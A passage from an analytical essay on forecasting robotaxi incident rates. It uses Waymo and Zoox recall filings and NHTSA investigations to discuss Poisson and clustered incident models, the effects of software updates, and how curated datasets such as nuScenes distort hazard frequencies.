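The last column comes from Koopman's blog post *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), which argued that the low score applied to all utility poles, perhaps because somebody had set one value wrongly for the whole category. Koopman labeled this explanation as speculation. Waymo lists the low score as a separate condition, which suggests that some poles got a higher one, but the wording doesn't make this certain. If Koopman is right, the other conditions must be rarer than in the table, because the fleet would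 otherwise have hit about 24 poles by that May.

He also maintains that there was no mapping error, since the alley's whole surface is drivable apart from the poles, and that changing the map was only a workaround. Waymo gave a slightly different account, writing that the updates were to ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the old map did not.

Koopman finds it shocking that the low score survived reviews, simulation and road tests. The other three conditions partly explain how it did. A wrong score doesn't affect the driving until a car heads for a pole with nothing else in the way, so a car can pass thousands of badly scored poles without hitting one. Road testing is a poor way to find a fault like this. At a rate of 1 in 1.25 million pullovers, a test program that made 100,000 pullovers would have a 92 percent chance of missing it.

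But engineers could have looked for each condition separately. If 1 pole in 100 gets a low score, checking the scores of 1,000 recorded poles should reveal about ten errors without a crash. Searching the map for poles without a hard edge would also find the first condition. This method works only for conditions that somebody thinks to check, though these checks were obvious after the crash. Waymo fixed both conditions, updating its software between May 29 and June 3 and moving every affected car to the new map by June 6.

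### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

A car can hit a chain without any unusual combination of circumstances. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which caused an injury. NHTSA had cited seven of them, from December 4, 2022, to April 25, 2024, and Waymo told the agency of nine more between February 28 and December 11, 2024.

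The filing doesn't give mileage, but sixteen collisions are enough to calculate a usable rate with mileage from other sources. Waymo passed its first million driverless miles in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), and had driven about 50 million by the end of 2024, according to EVMagz. It therefore drove about 49 million miles during the period of the collisions, which gives a rate of 0.33 per million miles, or one collision every 3.1 million miles, with a 95 percent Poisson interval of 0.19 to 0.53 per million. The invented rate in the earlier examples, one chain incident per 10 million miles, was about a third of this, but it covered only chains.

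At the old software's rate of 0.33 collisions per million miles, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would hit about 65 barriers annually (interval 37 to 106). Waymo has replaced that software.

The interval accounts only for chance, but the count itself is also uncertain. Some of the incidents in NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the document that opened the investigation, happened with a test driver in the car. If four of the 16 barrier collisions did too, they don't belong in a rate per driverless mile, and the rate falls to 0.24. The rate could also be higher, because Waymo doesn't state in the recall filing that the 16 were all there were. A better calculation needs miles and incidents by month and area, with and without a human supervisor on board. NHTSA asked for these figures in its second information request, but the recall filing doesn't include them.

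Outsiders also cannot check whether the rate changed over the two years. Waymo drove about half of the 49 million miles after July 2024, so at a constant rate about eight of the 16 collisions should have happened after that month. The filing gives only the first and last dates of the nine later collisions, so between one and eight of them happened after July 2024.

The filing doesn't identify which software version the car in the last collision was running. The collision happened on December 11, 2024, after Waymo released the new software on November 7 but before the last vehicle received it on December 26. It is evidence against the remedy only if the car had the new version. In that case, the remedy didn't prevent every such collision, but Waymo claims only that it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of them.

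The months after the rollout would be a better test. Waymo had driven about 71 million miles by March 2025, so the updated fleet had covered about 21 million. At the old rate, it would have been expected to hit about seven barriers over that distance, with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting none. Hitting none would therefore be strong evidence that the update worked. Waymo's filing from that May lists no collisions after December 11, but Waymo doesn't say in it that there were none.

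The filing also doesn't give enough detail to sort the 16 collisions by cause. Waymo attributes them either to how the software detected the object or to how it responded after detecting it. Failing to detect a chain is a detection problem, while detecting a closed gate but predicting that it will open is a planning problem that better cameras won't fix. Gates also change position after they have been mapped, which NHTSA asked about in its second request. If the 16 collisions involved three or four separate faults, an update that fixed the most common one could lower the total a lot while collisions from the other faults continued at the same rate.

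### What "100 percent with defect" means

In all three filings, Waymo estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had the defect, meaning that every one had the faulty software. The figure doesn't measure how many crashed or would eventually have crashed.

| | Towed truck | Pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles recalled | 444 | 672 | 1,212 |
| Estimated percentage with the defect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
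| Collisions described | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Injuries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time from first collision to last vehicle updated | 32 days | 16 days | just over 2 years |

Even if a different car was involved each time, only 1.3 percent of the vehicles in the barrier recall hit a barrier. At 0.33 collisions per million miles, a robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would hit one about every 60 years. A fleet of 4,000 such cars, all with the same defect, would hit 65 a year.

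With faulty bolts, the percentage of cars affected helps with forecasting. If 3 percent of 1,000 cars have a cracked bolt, 30 cars are dangerous and the other 970 are fine, so an inspector who finds the 30 has solved the problem. A software fault always affects all or nearly all of the cars, so the forecast depends entirely on how often they encounter the hazard and what the software does when they do.

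This is also why a single collision can justify recalling a whole fleet. Only one Waymo hit a pole, but the other 671 vehicles would have done the same thing in the same alley, because the cause wasn't specific to that car, as a loose sensor would have been. In a later case involving a school bus, NHTSA similarly inferred from one incident and the fleet's mileage that there had probably been others.

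### Waymo's account

On its blog, Waymo described the towed-truck recall as voluntary and presented it as a way of informing the public about an update that was already under way. In the filing itself, the company wrote that it was submitting the report to fulfill its notification obligations. Both can be true. NHTSA hadn't ordered the recall, but once a company decides that it has a safety defect, reporting it isn't optional. (The filing dates the decision to February 7, 2023, ten months before the collisions, evidently a slip for 2024.)

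Waymo also stressed that the towed-truck collisions were minor. The three filings describe 19 collisions and no injuries, which supports the point but is still compatible with one in seven such collisions causing an injury. The pole collision was minor partly because a car that is pulling over is usually going slowly. At 25 mph instead of 8, the car would have had about ten times as much kinetic energy. The barrier filing gives no speeds.

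The filings are most convincing about the repairs. For the pole and the pickup, they give the dates of the collision, the first update and the last, all within a short time. Outsiders can't verify the updates themselves, but a company under investigation would be foolish to put a false date in a federal filing.

The claim that Waymo found the barrier problem itself is harder to assess. The company wrote that its internal safety processes had already flagged these collisions as an area for improvement, and that software updates were in progress when NHTSA's examination began in May 2024. That is believable, since the first collision on the list was 17 months old by then. But Waymo doesn't say when it discovered the problem, or why a complete remedy took two years when the pole problem took 16 days to fix. The barrier problem may have been harder to fix, or Waymo may have given it a lower priority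 because nobody was getting hurt. NHTSA showed more concern, noting in its first information request that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid."

NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and barrier recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The investigation began with 22 reports, 17 of them crashes. By the end there were 367 reports and 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Those totals cover every kind of behavior under investigation, and at least 90 of the crashes don't appear in any of the three recalls. An estimate of how often Waymo's cars hit stationary objects would therefore probably be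 too low if it relied on the recall filings alone.

### Sudden braking at Zoox

NHTSA opened a similar investigation of another company, Zoox, in May 2024 after two Toyota Highlanders with Zoox's driving system braked suddenly and a motorcyclist ran into the back of each. According to NHTSA, both crashes happened in daylight and within the system's operating domain, and both caused minor injuries. When the agency closed the investigation in March 2025, it covered four crashes and 258 vehicles (NHTSA, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025).

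As with the pole, the crash required both a software error and someone following too closely to stop. If the cars braked for no good reason 100 times and had a close follower 4 of those times, there would be 4 crashes and 96 incidents that nobody had to report. The two conditions could easily be related, since a car in heavy traffic has more to react to and more vehicles close behind it. Outsiders can't calculate a rate from Zoox's four crashes without knowing its mileage.

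## Incidents that come in clusters and rates that change

The Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent and that their rate is constant. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway work zones at least 13 times, on dates that are hard to square with independence. There was one entry on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18, according to the amended recall report that Waymo sent NHTSA in July. If 13 independent incidents fell at random within those 38 days, the chance of all of them landing on three days or fewer would be about 1 in 26 billion. (Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time, which leaves fewer days to choose from, but that comes nowhere near explaining the pattern.)

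In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Human drivers also follow one another into badly marked closures, but they differ in eyesight, habits and attention, so some of them will notice the cones. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car misreads the cones, the next one to approach in the same way probably will too. They use the same maps too, so a closure missing from the map is missing for all of them. A busy service also sends many cars down the same few freeways in one evening. The two taxis that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix were an early example of this kind of repeated error.

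### The compound Poisson model

The compound Poisson model allows for clusters. In it, occasions such as a badly marked closure on a particular night arise independently at a constant rate, and each involves a varying number of vehicles, K.

To see what this does to the total, sort the occasions by size. The number of occasions with exactly five vehicles follows an ordinary Poisson distribution, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. Each of those occasions adds five incidents instead of one, which multiplies the mean by 5 and the variance by 25. Adding up all the sizes gives:

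expected incidents = expected occasions × E[K]

variance = expected occasions × E[K²]

variance ÷ expected incidents = E[K²] ÷ E[K]

E[K] is the average number of vehicles per occasion, and E[K²] is the average of its square. If every occasion involves one vehicle, the ratio E[K²]/E[K] is 1 and the model is the ordinary Poisson. Grouping the work-zone entries by day gives groups of 1, 5 and 7. These sizes add up to 13 and their squares to 75, so the ratio is 75/13, or about 5.8.

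Suppose a fleet averages one work-zone entry a week. The table compares independent entries with entries that come in groups of 1, 5 or 7, with each size equally likely.

| | Independent entries | Groups of 1, 5 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average entries a week | 1 | 1 |
| Weeks with no entries | 37% | 79% |
| Weeks with five or more | 0.4% | 14% |
| Weeks with seven or more | 0.008% | 8% |

A safety manager who relied on the ordinary model would expect a week with seven entries about once in 230 years. When incidents cluster, such a week occurs about once every three months. Most weeks also have fewer entries than the ordinary model predicts, so for much of the year the manager would think the fleet was doing well.

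Clusters also make the rate harder to estimate. Dividing 13 by the ratio of 5.8 gives an effective sample size of about 2.3, so the 13 entries are about as informative as 2.3 independent ones. If the entries are treated as independent, they are compatible with an expected count of 7 to 22 over the same driving. If they are treated as three occasions averaging 4.3 vehicles each, the range widens to 3 to 38, and even that doesn't include the uncertainty about the average cluster size.

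Grouping by day is a simplification, because Waymo doesn't specify in the report which cars entered which closure. If the five Phoenix entries on April 19 were split three and two between two sites, and the seven Bay Area entries were split four and three, the ratio falls to 3.0. If the Phoenix entries on April 11 and April 19 all involved the same badly marked ramp, the ratio rises to 6.5. Three days of incidents are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but it is clearly well above 1.

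The largest clusters have the most influence on the ratio because their sizes are squared. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at dark traffic lights, and the company had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. If 100 other stalls had each involved a single car, the blackout would raise the ratio for stalls from 1 to about 25. A forecast based on a year without a blackout would miss this increase.

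### Why a small test fleet sees fewer clusters

A test program may not reveal that a hazard causes clusters. Suppose an average of 0.05 test cars enter each badly marked freeway closure. If the company then launches a service with 100 times as many cars on the same freeway, the average rises to 5. If closures occur independently at a constant rate and the number of cars entering each one follows a Poisson distribution, the ratio of variance to mean for the total number of entries is 1 plus the average per closure. The ratio is 6 for the service but only 1.05 for the test fleet, which is practically indistinguishable from the ratio of 1 expected if cars entered independently.

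The way a fleet grows therefore affects how many incidents it has on its worst days. Doubling a fleet's mileage doubles the expected number of incidents, whether the company opens in new cities or puts twice as many cars on the same freeways. But expanding to new cities mostly produces more clusters, while adding cars to the same freeways mostly produces larger ones, such as seven cars having incidents in a work zone on the same night.

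Clustering also means that a mile driven by a sparse test fleet can be more informative than a mile driven by a dense one. If a dense fleet would average 4.3 incidents per occasion, the multiplier in the rule of three rises from 3 to 13. When test cars rarely pass the same closure, the multiplier stays close to 3.

### School buses: a fault that arrived with an update

A hazard's rate stays constant only if changes to the software don't affect the hazard. In late 2025, an update changed how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and then drove on too early.

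The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of August 20, 2025, changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path. The features for priority vehicles caused this problem only in combination with the new predictions.

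Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September. Its field monitoring detected the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph, then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company knew of 12 citations for this behavior, from September 25 to November 14, and no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. Waymo then sent out a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, which reached all the affected cars between November 5 and 17.

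Waymo's cars had driven about 71 million driverless miles by March 2025, but those miles couldn't have revealed this fault because it didn't exist yet. Applying the rule of three to them would have put the upper limit on this behavior at 0.04 incidents per million miles. From April to December, the fleet averaged about 2.5 million miles a week. At that pace, it drove about 18 million miles between the first citation and the last, which gives 0.66 citations per million miles, about 16 times that limit. The true incident rate was higher, since the police don't cite every violation.

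### School buses after the hotfix

The violations continued. The Austin school district documented 19 and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Five of the Austin incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had issued updates to solve the problem, according to a district letter cited by The Robot Report. Waymo may have been referring to a change made before the November hotfix.

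The district also asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were loading and unloading. This would have prevented most encounters with the hazard even if the software had not been fixed. In a message to the company, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had complied or planned to, and whether it had developed a fix.

A year later, on November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency had found that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The total number of incidents is not public, and a query is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

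The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so a majority of incidents after the fix doesn't show that it failed. There were about 9 school weeks between mid-September and November 17, 2025, and roughly 35 between then and when the query opened. If NHTSA's count starts in mid-September and the fix did nothing, about 80 percent of the incidents should have come after it. If the actual share was 60 percent, the weekly rate fell by about three-fifths. If it was 90 percent, the rate more than doubled. The fleet also drove more miles per week in 2026, so the change in the rate per mile was more favorable than these weekly figures suggest. Without the total number of incidents and their dates, outsiders can tell that the fix didn't eliminate the hazard, but not how well it worked.

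Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly strong evidence of an improvement by then. At the pace of fall 2025, the fleet would have received about 33 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. Even if citations always came in groups of five, the chance of none would be about 1 in 700. The calculation assumes that police and school districts kept issuing citations as readily as before. It also can't show that the November hotfix was responsible, since Waymo kept changing the software afterward.

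Some incidents may have had other causes. In January 2026, according to HeadTopics, a Waymo stopped for a school bus but moved off after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Correcting the software's predictions wouldn't prevent that. An analyst who divides incidents by cause would treat the software fault and the worker's mistake separately, each with its own rate, and the hotfix as a remedy for only the first.

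### Floods and freeways: exposure that changes

The incident rate can also change while the software stays the same, if the cars meet the hazard more or less often. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that could do the same on faster roads. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reported that a permanent software fix was still in development that May.

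Floods depend heavily on place and season, so the average number of flooded roads per mile is a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives 190 million miles a year in dry cities and 10 million in a wet city. If it meets a flooded road once every 100 million miles in the dry cities and once every million miles in the wet city, it should expect about 12 encounters a year. If the company doubles its service in the wet city, total mileage rises by only 5 percent, but the expected number of encounters rises to about 22. Most of these encounters may cluster in a few storms.

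On the day of the incident, Waymo reduced this exposure by restricting driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. This interim remedy lowers the encounter rate but doesn't change the probability of failure per encounter. If a road floods where these restrictions don't apply, the car may still slow down without stopping. A forecaster should count the restriction as a reduction in encounters, and reverse that adjustment if Waymo relaxes the rules before the permanent fix arrives. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy.

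Freeways were a larger change. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Waymo's long record on city streets gave almost no evidence about freeway ramps and lane closures at highway speed. The first work-zone entries in the recall occurred five months after public freeway service began.

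### The work zones after the June recall

Waymo tried to fix the work-zone problem in stages. After the Phoenix entries in April, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. The seven Bay Area entries followed in May, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car had the update.

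The software was meant to recognize construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered one.

How strongly an incident-free July would have shown that the fix worked depends on whether the 13 entries in 38 days were independent. If they were, the chance of 30 clean days at the old rate would be about 1 in 30,000, so a clean month would be overwhelming evidence for the fix. But if the entries came from three occasions, the chance would be about 1 in 11. A manager who ignored clustering could therefore become confident in the fix far too early.

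The problem had returned by fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury. Potter reported that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three Burlingame entries happened on separate occasions.

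The discrepancy affects the forecast. Assuming the eight incidents include the three at Burlingame and the other five happened singly, the ratio of variance to mean for the fall incidents is 2.1 if Burlingame counts as one occasion and 1.5 if it counts as three. Both are below the spring figure of 5.8. Better warnings between cars, more help from remote workers, or chance could have made the clusters smaller.

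On November 6, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers reported that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A rolling police roadblock is a different situation, even if a human driver would know to hold back in both.

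Waymo narrowed its operating domain at about the same time so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through coned-off work areas, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). A restriction like this depends on accurate information about where closures are. After California's order that month, Waymo suspended freeway service altogether, a measure that doesn't depend on that information.

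There were 13 entries in 38 days of spring and 11 in 40 days of fall, but these counts aren't enough to tell how much the June remedy reduced the rate per mile, if at all, because the number of freeway miles in each period isn't public. Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, and freeway service had expanded to Miami and Austin by November. The rate fell by more than 70 percent if the cars drove three times as many freeway miles in the fall, but by only about 15 percent if they drove the same number. Even with perfect mileage data, the estimate would be very uncertain because there were so few separate occasions. The fall incidents do show that the remedy was far from complete.

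### The two recalls of November 2026

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first, 26E086, concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had not finished a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The second recall, 26E087, concerns intersections where an officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to May 8. The car had stopped at the officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer and the intersection looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

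The crash required a hand signal, a blocked view and a hidden vehicle at the same time, so it was presumably rare. The car may well have made the same mistake on other occasions when nothing was coming. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, 26 weeks after the crash. At the spring pace of just under 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 100 million miles in that time, many of them with the old software. If such a crash happens once in 240 million miles, roughly the distance the fleet had covered by May 8, at most about 0.4 more crashes would be expected before the update was complete. No other such crash is known, but that was the most likely outcome even without the update.

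### What a fix does to the forecast

A forecaster who learns of an update shouldn't set the expected count to zero. A better starting point is:

expected count = (old rate × share of incidents remaining + rate of new faults) × future miles

Suppose the old software had 0.5 incidents per million miles, and the fleet drives 200 million miles a year. Without an update, the forecast is 100 incidents a year. If an update prevents 80 percent of them, the forecast falls to 20. If the same update also introduces a fault that causes 0.05 incidents per million miles, the forecast is 30.

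The total then rises again as the fleet grows. Suppose the update introduces no new faults and the fleet doubles its mileage every nine months, about as fast as Waymo's vehicle counts grew from 2024 to 2026. After 21 months, the total would be back at 100 a year. To keep it at 20, the engineers would have to halve the rate per mile every nine months.

The share remaining after a fix is the hardest number to estimate. Engineers can run the new software in simulation on the recorded incidents, but success there shows only that the fix handles the cases that prompted it, and the next closure will have different cones. A held-out test set helps here too, but because the 13 entries come from three occasions, the engineers should hold back all the entries from one occasion.

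### How much earlier mileage still counts

A software update also makes it unclear how much the miles driven before it should count. Suppose a hazard caused no incidents in 71 million miles with the old software or in 5 million miles with the new. If all the miles count, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.04 incidents per million miles. If only the new miles count, the limit is 0.6. Counting each old mile as half a new one gives 0.07, but that weight is hard to justify.

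A fixed discount also doesn't fit the school-bus case very well. For a given hazard, an update either leaves the software's behavior essentially unchanged, so the old miles remain good evidence, or introduces a new fault, about which the old miles provide no evidence. It is more natural to estimate the chance that the update introduced a fault and revise that estimate as new miles come in.

Suppose one release in 50 introduces a fault as common as the school-bus fault, which caused 0.66 incidents per million miles. Before the new software has driven any miles, the chance that it has such a fault is 2 percent, however good the old software's record was. After 1 million incident-free miles, the chance is about 1 percent. After 5 million, which a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year covers in nine days, it is below 0.1 percent. The chance would fall more slowly if incidents came in clusters.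 If the new fault instead causes one incident per 100 million miles, 5 million incident-free miles reduce the chance only from 2 percent to 1.9 percent.

A large fleet can therefore rule out common new faults within days, but rare ones may still be undetected when the software version that introduced them is replaced. If a company releases new software every six weeks, each version drives about 24 million miles at this pace. Counting only the miles on the current version, even a record of no incidents could not bring the upper limit below about 25 incidents a year. To claim fewer, the company needs evidence that the miles driven on earlier versions still apply to the current one.

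The best evidence would probably come from running both versions of the software on the same recorded drives and examining every case where they behave differently. Arguing that the engineers didn't touch the relevant code is riskier. Before August 2025, for example, someone could have argued in good faith that a change to how the software predicts other road users' behavior left its rules for school buses intact.

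### One fix reaches every car, and so does one fault

The case for fleet learning is that a robotaxi company can use one car's mistake to correct all of them. A human driver ticketed for passing a stopped school bus may learn from it, but the driver behind her doesn't. Waymo installed its school-bus hotfix in 3,067 vehicles in 12 days, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people, and it restricted driving in flood-prone conditions on the day of the incident.

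Cars can also share warnings about a hazard while it is still there. If the first car to enter a closure had triggered a warning that kept the others out, the three occasions in spring 2026 would have produced three entries instead of 13, a reduction of 77 percent, even if the software had been no better at recognizing cones. This depends on a person or system noticing the first mistake quickly, which is difficult when a car enters a work zone because it hasn't recognized it.

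The connection that delivers fixes to a fleet can also deliver faults. The August 2025 release put the school-bus fault into thousands of cars within about a month, and the last car received its hotfix eight weeks after the first known event. Thousands of human drivers wouldn't all start making the same new mistake in the same month. Running one software version across a fleet therefore lets a company correct faults faster, but it also makes clusters of incidents larger.

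Releasing an update gradually limits the damage a fault can do but slows its detection. With the fleet driving 2.5 million miles a week, a fault that causes 0.66 incidents per million miles would cause about 1.7 a week if every car had the new software. If only 5 percent of the cars had it, the average wait for the first incident would be 12 weeks instead of four days. A company could wait that long before a wider release, but few would want to delay the update's other improvements, some of which may prevent crashes. For a fault that causes one incident in 100 million miles, the average wait with 5 percent of the cars updated would be about 15 years.

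## From test-set frequency to expected incidents on the road

The incident rates given so far have mostly come from cars already in service. Before a launch, a developer may have only a held-out test set, and a hazard's share of that set does not give its frequency on the road. Suppose 50 of a test set's 1,000 clips show an emergency vehicle stopped in the car's lane. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, so at 20 mph the whole set covers about 111 miles. If the hazard were as frequent on the road as in the test set, a car would meet such a vehicle every 2.2 miles, and a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would have 90 million encounters.

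If the real rate is one encounter with a stopped emergency vehicle per 1,000 miles, the fleet will have 200,000 encounters in 200 million miles. At that rate, a random selection of 1,000 clips would most likely show no stopped emergency vehicles. The test set has 50 such clips because someone searched for them.

### What a test set counts

Estimating incidents on the road requires a count of encounters, but a test set gives a count of images, even if nobody has enriched it with hard cases. If a car waits behind a fire truck for two minutes, that one encounter fills six 20-second clips, or 240 images at two labeled images per second. A car that passes another fire truck at 65 mph may record it in a dozen images. Hazards that hold a car up therefore make up a larger share of the images than of the encounters.

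Enrichment usually distorts the frequency much more. Labeling is expensive, and engineers would learn very little from another thousand images of an empty lane. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company now called Motional chose the 93,000 images of its nuImages dataset. It selected about 75 percent of them because an object detector gave uncertain results on them, focusing on rare classes such as bicycles and on rain, snow and darkness. It drew the other 25 percent uniformly to keep part of the set representative.

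The scoring rules can also exclude a hazard that appears in the test set, so a model could miss it every time without lowering its headline score.

### Emergency vehicles in nuScenes

The older nuScenes dataset, from the same company, has all three problems. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) hand-picked 1,000 "interesting" scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. They looked for busy intersections, jaywalkers and rare objects such as ambulances. Annotators drew a box around each object twice per second of video and assigned it to one of 23 classes.

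*NuScenes Dataset*, a summary card that reproduces a table from the dataset's website, lists 49 boxes for ambulances and 638 for police vehicles, together 0.06 percent of the 1,166,187 boxes in the table. The paper gives a total of 1.4 million, presumably because the table leaves out the scenes held back for testing. Cars have 493,322 boxes, about 10,000 for every ambulance box.

An ambulance that stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes, so the 49 boxes could come from as few as two ambulances and amount to 25 seconds of one ambulance in view. The table also doesn't separate police cars blocking a lane from those driving past or parked at the curb, and only a few may have been in the way. People chose the scenes by hand, partly for their rare objects, so nobody could calculate an encounter rate from these counts even if the table made that distinction.

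The detection score ignores ambulances and police vehicles. Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes, which left ten classes for the detection task. Their conversion table marks both vehicle types as "void" for detection and tracking. A detector would lose nothing for missing every ambulance, but it would probably lose a little for reporting one as a truck, because the scoring program would count a false alarm where no truck was labeled.

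The score counts police officers as pedestrians, and their 727 boxes make up about 0.3 percent of the pedestrian boxes. A detector gets full credit for finding a person in the road, whether or not it recognizes that the person is directing traffic.

The score weights the rarer of its ten classes out of proportion to their frequency. Half of the overall score is an average precision in which each class counts equally, so construction vehicles, with about 1 percent of the boxes, make up 10 percent of that average. Equal weighting was sensible because, as Fong and colleagues point out, researchers using the earlier KITTI dataset had mostly compared results for cars and neglected everything else. But a forecaster can't use the score to estimate performance on the road, where construction vehicles make up less than a tenth of traffic and there are also ambulances, which the score leaves out.

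### What "long-tail" means in the Waymo dataset

Waymo has published a dataset for testing models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset's 4,021 clips as long-tail situations, which occur with "a frequency of less than 0.03%." This figure is a share of miles, so it isn't the number a forecaster needs.

One case study began with 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Software searched the logs for scenes in categories such as construction, cut-ins and debris, and picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total.

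To turn this into encounters, an analyst has to assume a length for each one. A 20-second clip at 20 mph covers 0.11 miles, so 2,070 miles would make about 18,600 clips, or one for every 340 miles driven overall. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would encounter about 580,000 such scenes. At 60 mph, each clip would cover three times the distance, and the annual number would fall to about 190,000. At either speed, a situation that takes up 0.03 percent of the miles would occur more than 500 times a day across the fleet.

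The figure also pools 11 categories. One of them, "special vehicles," includes both emergency vehicles blocking the road and those the car has to pull over for. A developer can't tell from the total how often a car will encounter a stopped fire truck.

The 0.03 percent may also be too low. Reviewers checked only the scenes that the software picked out, so the total excludes any it missed. If somebody reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen miles from the rest of the logs and found nothing unusual, such scenes could still occur on up to 0.3 percent of miles by the rule of three, which is ten times the published share.

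Other datasets define rarity relative to an existing dataset. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 scenarios, some of which qualify as long-tail because they fall outside the most common 80 percent of nuScenes. Night driving counts as long-tail because 88 percent of nuScenes scenes were recorded by day, but a robotaxi service that runs around the clock might do a third of its driving in the dark.

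*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) counts how often terms appear across 14 merged datasets and finds police officers, ships and geese among the rarest. The merged collection still had too few rare scenes, so the researchers added Waymo's long-tail clips. This is a good way to train a model, but it makes rare scenes more frequent in the data without changing how often they occur on the road.

### Undoing the selection with sampling weights

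If a developer recorded how it chose its clips, it can correct for that selection by weighting each labeled clip by one divided by its chance of being selected. A clip with a 1 in 30 chance of selection then counts as 30 clips from the logs.

As an invented example, suppose a developer has logged a million 20-second clips, which cover about 111,000 miles at 20 mph. Software flags 10,000 of them as probably hard. The developer labels half of the flagged clips and one in 30 of the others.

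| | Flagged as hard | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips in the logs | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Clips labeled | 5,000 | 33,000 | 38,000 |
| Weight of each labeled clip | 2 | 30 | – |
| Labeled clips with a stopped emergency vehicle | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Estimated number in the logs | 80 | 30 | 110 |

The 41 encounters in 38,000 clips come to one every 103 miles without weights. The weighted rate is 110 encounters in 111,000 miles, or one every 1,010 miles, so the unweighted forecast would be about ten times too high.

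The single unflagged clip accounts for 30 of the 110 encounters. Under the Poisson model, an observed count of one is consistent with an expected count from 0.03 to 5.6, so even if the flagged group were known exactly, the total could be between about 81 and 247, or one encounter every 450 to 1,370 miles. To narrow this range much, the developer has to label more unflagged clips rather than more flagged ones.

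For nuImages, the 25 percent of images drawn uniformly are the safest basis for estimating frequencies, because images chosen by a detector's uncertainty have no simple selection probability to divide by. Even the uniformly drawn images represent only the logs they came from, so a developer whose logs are all from downtown needs another source for freeway frequencies.

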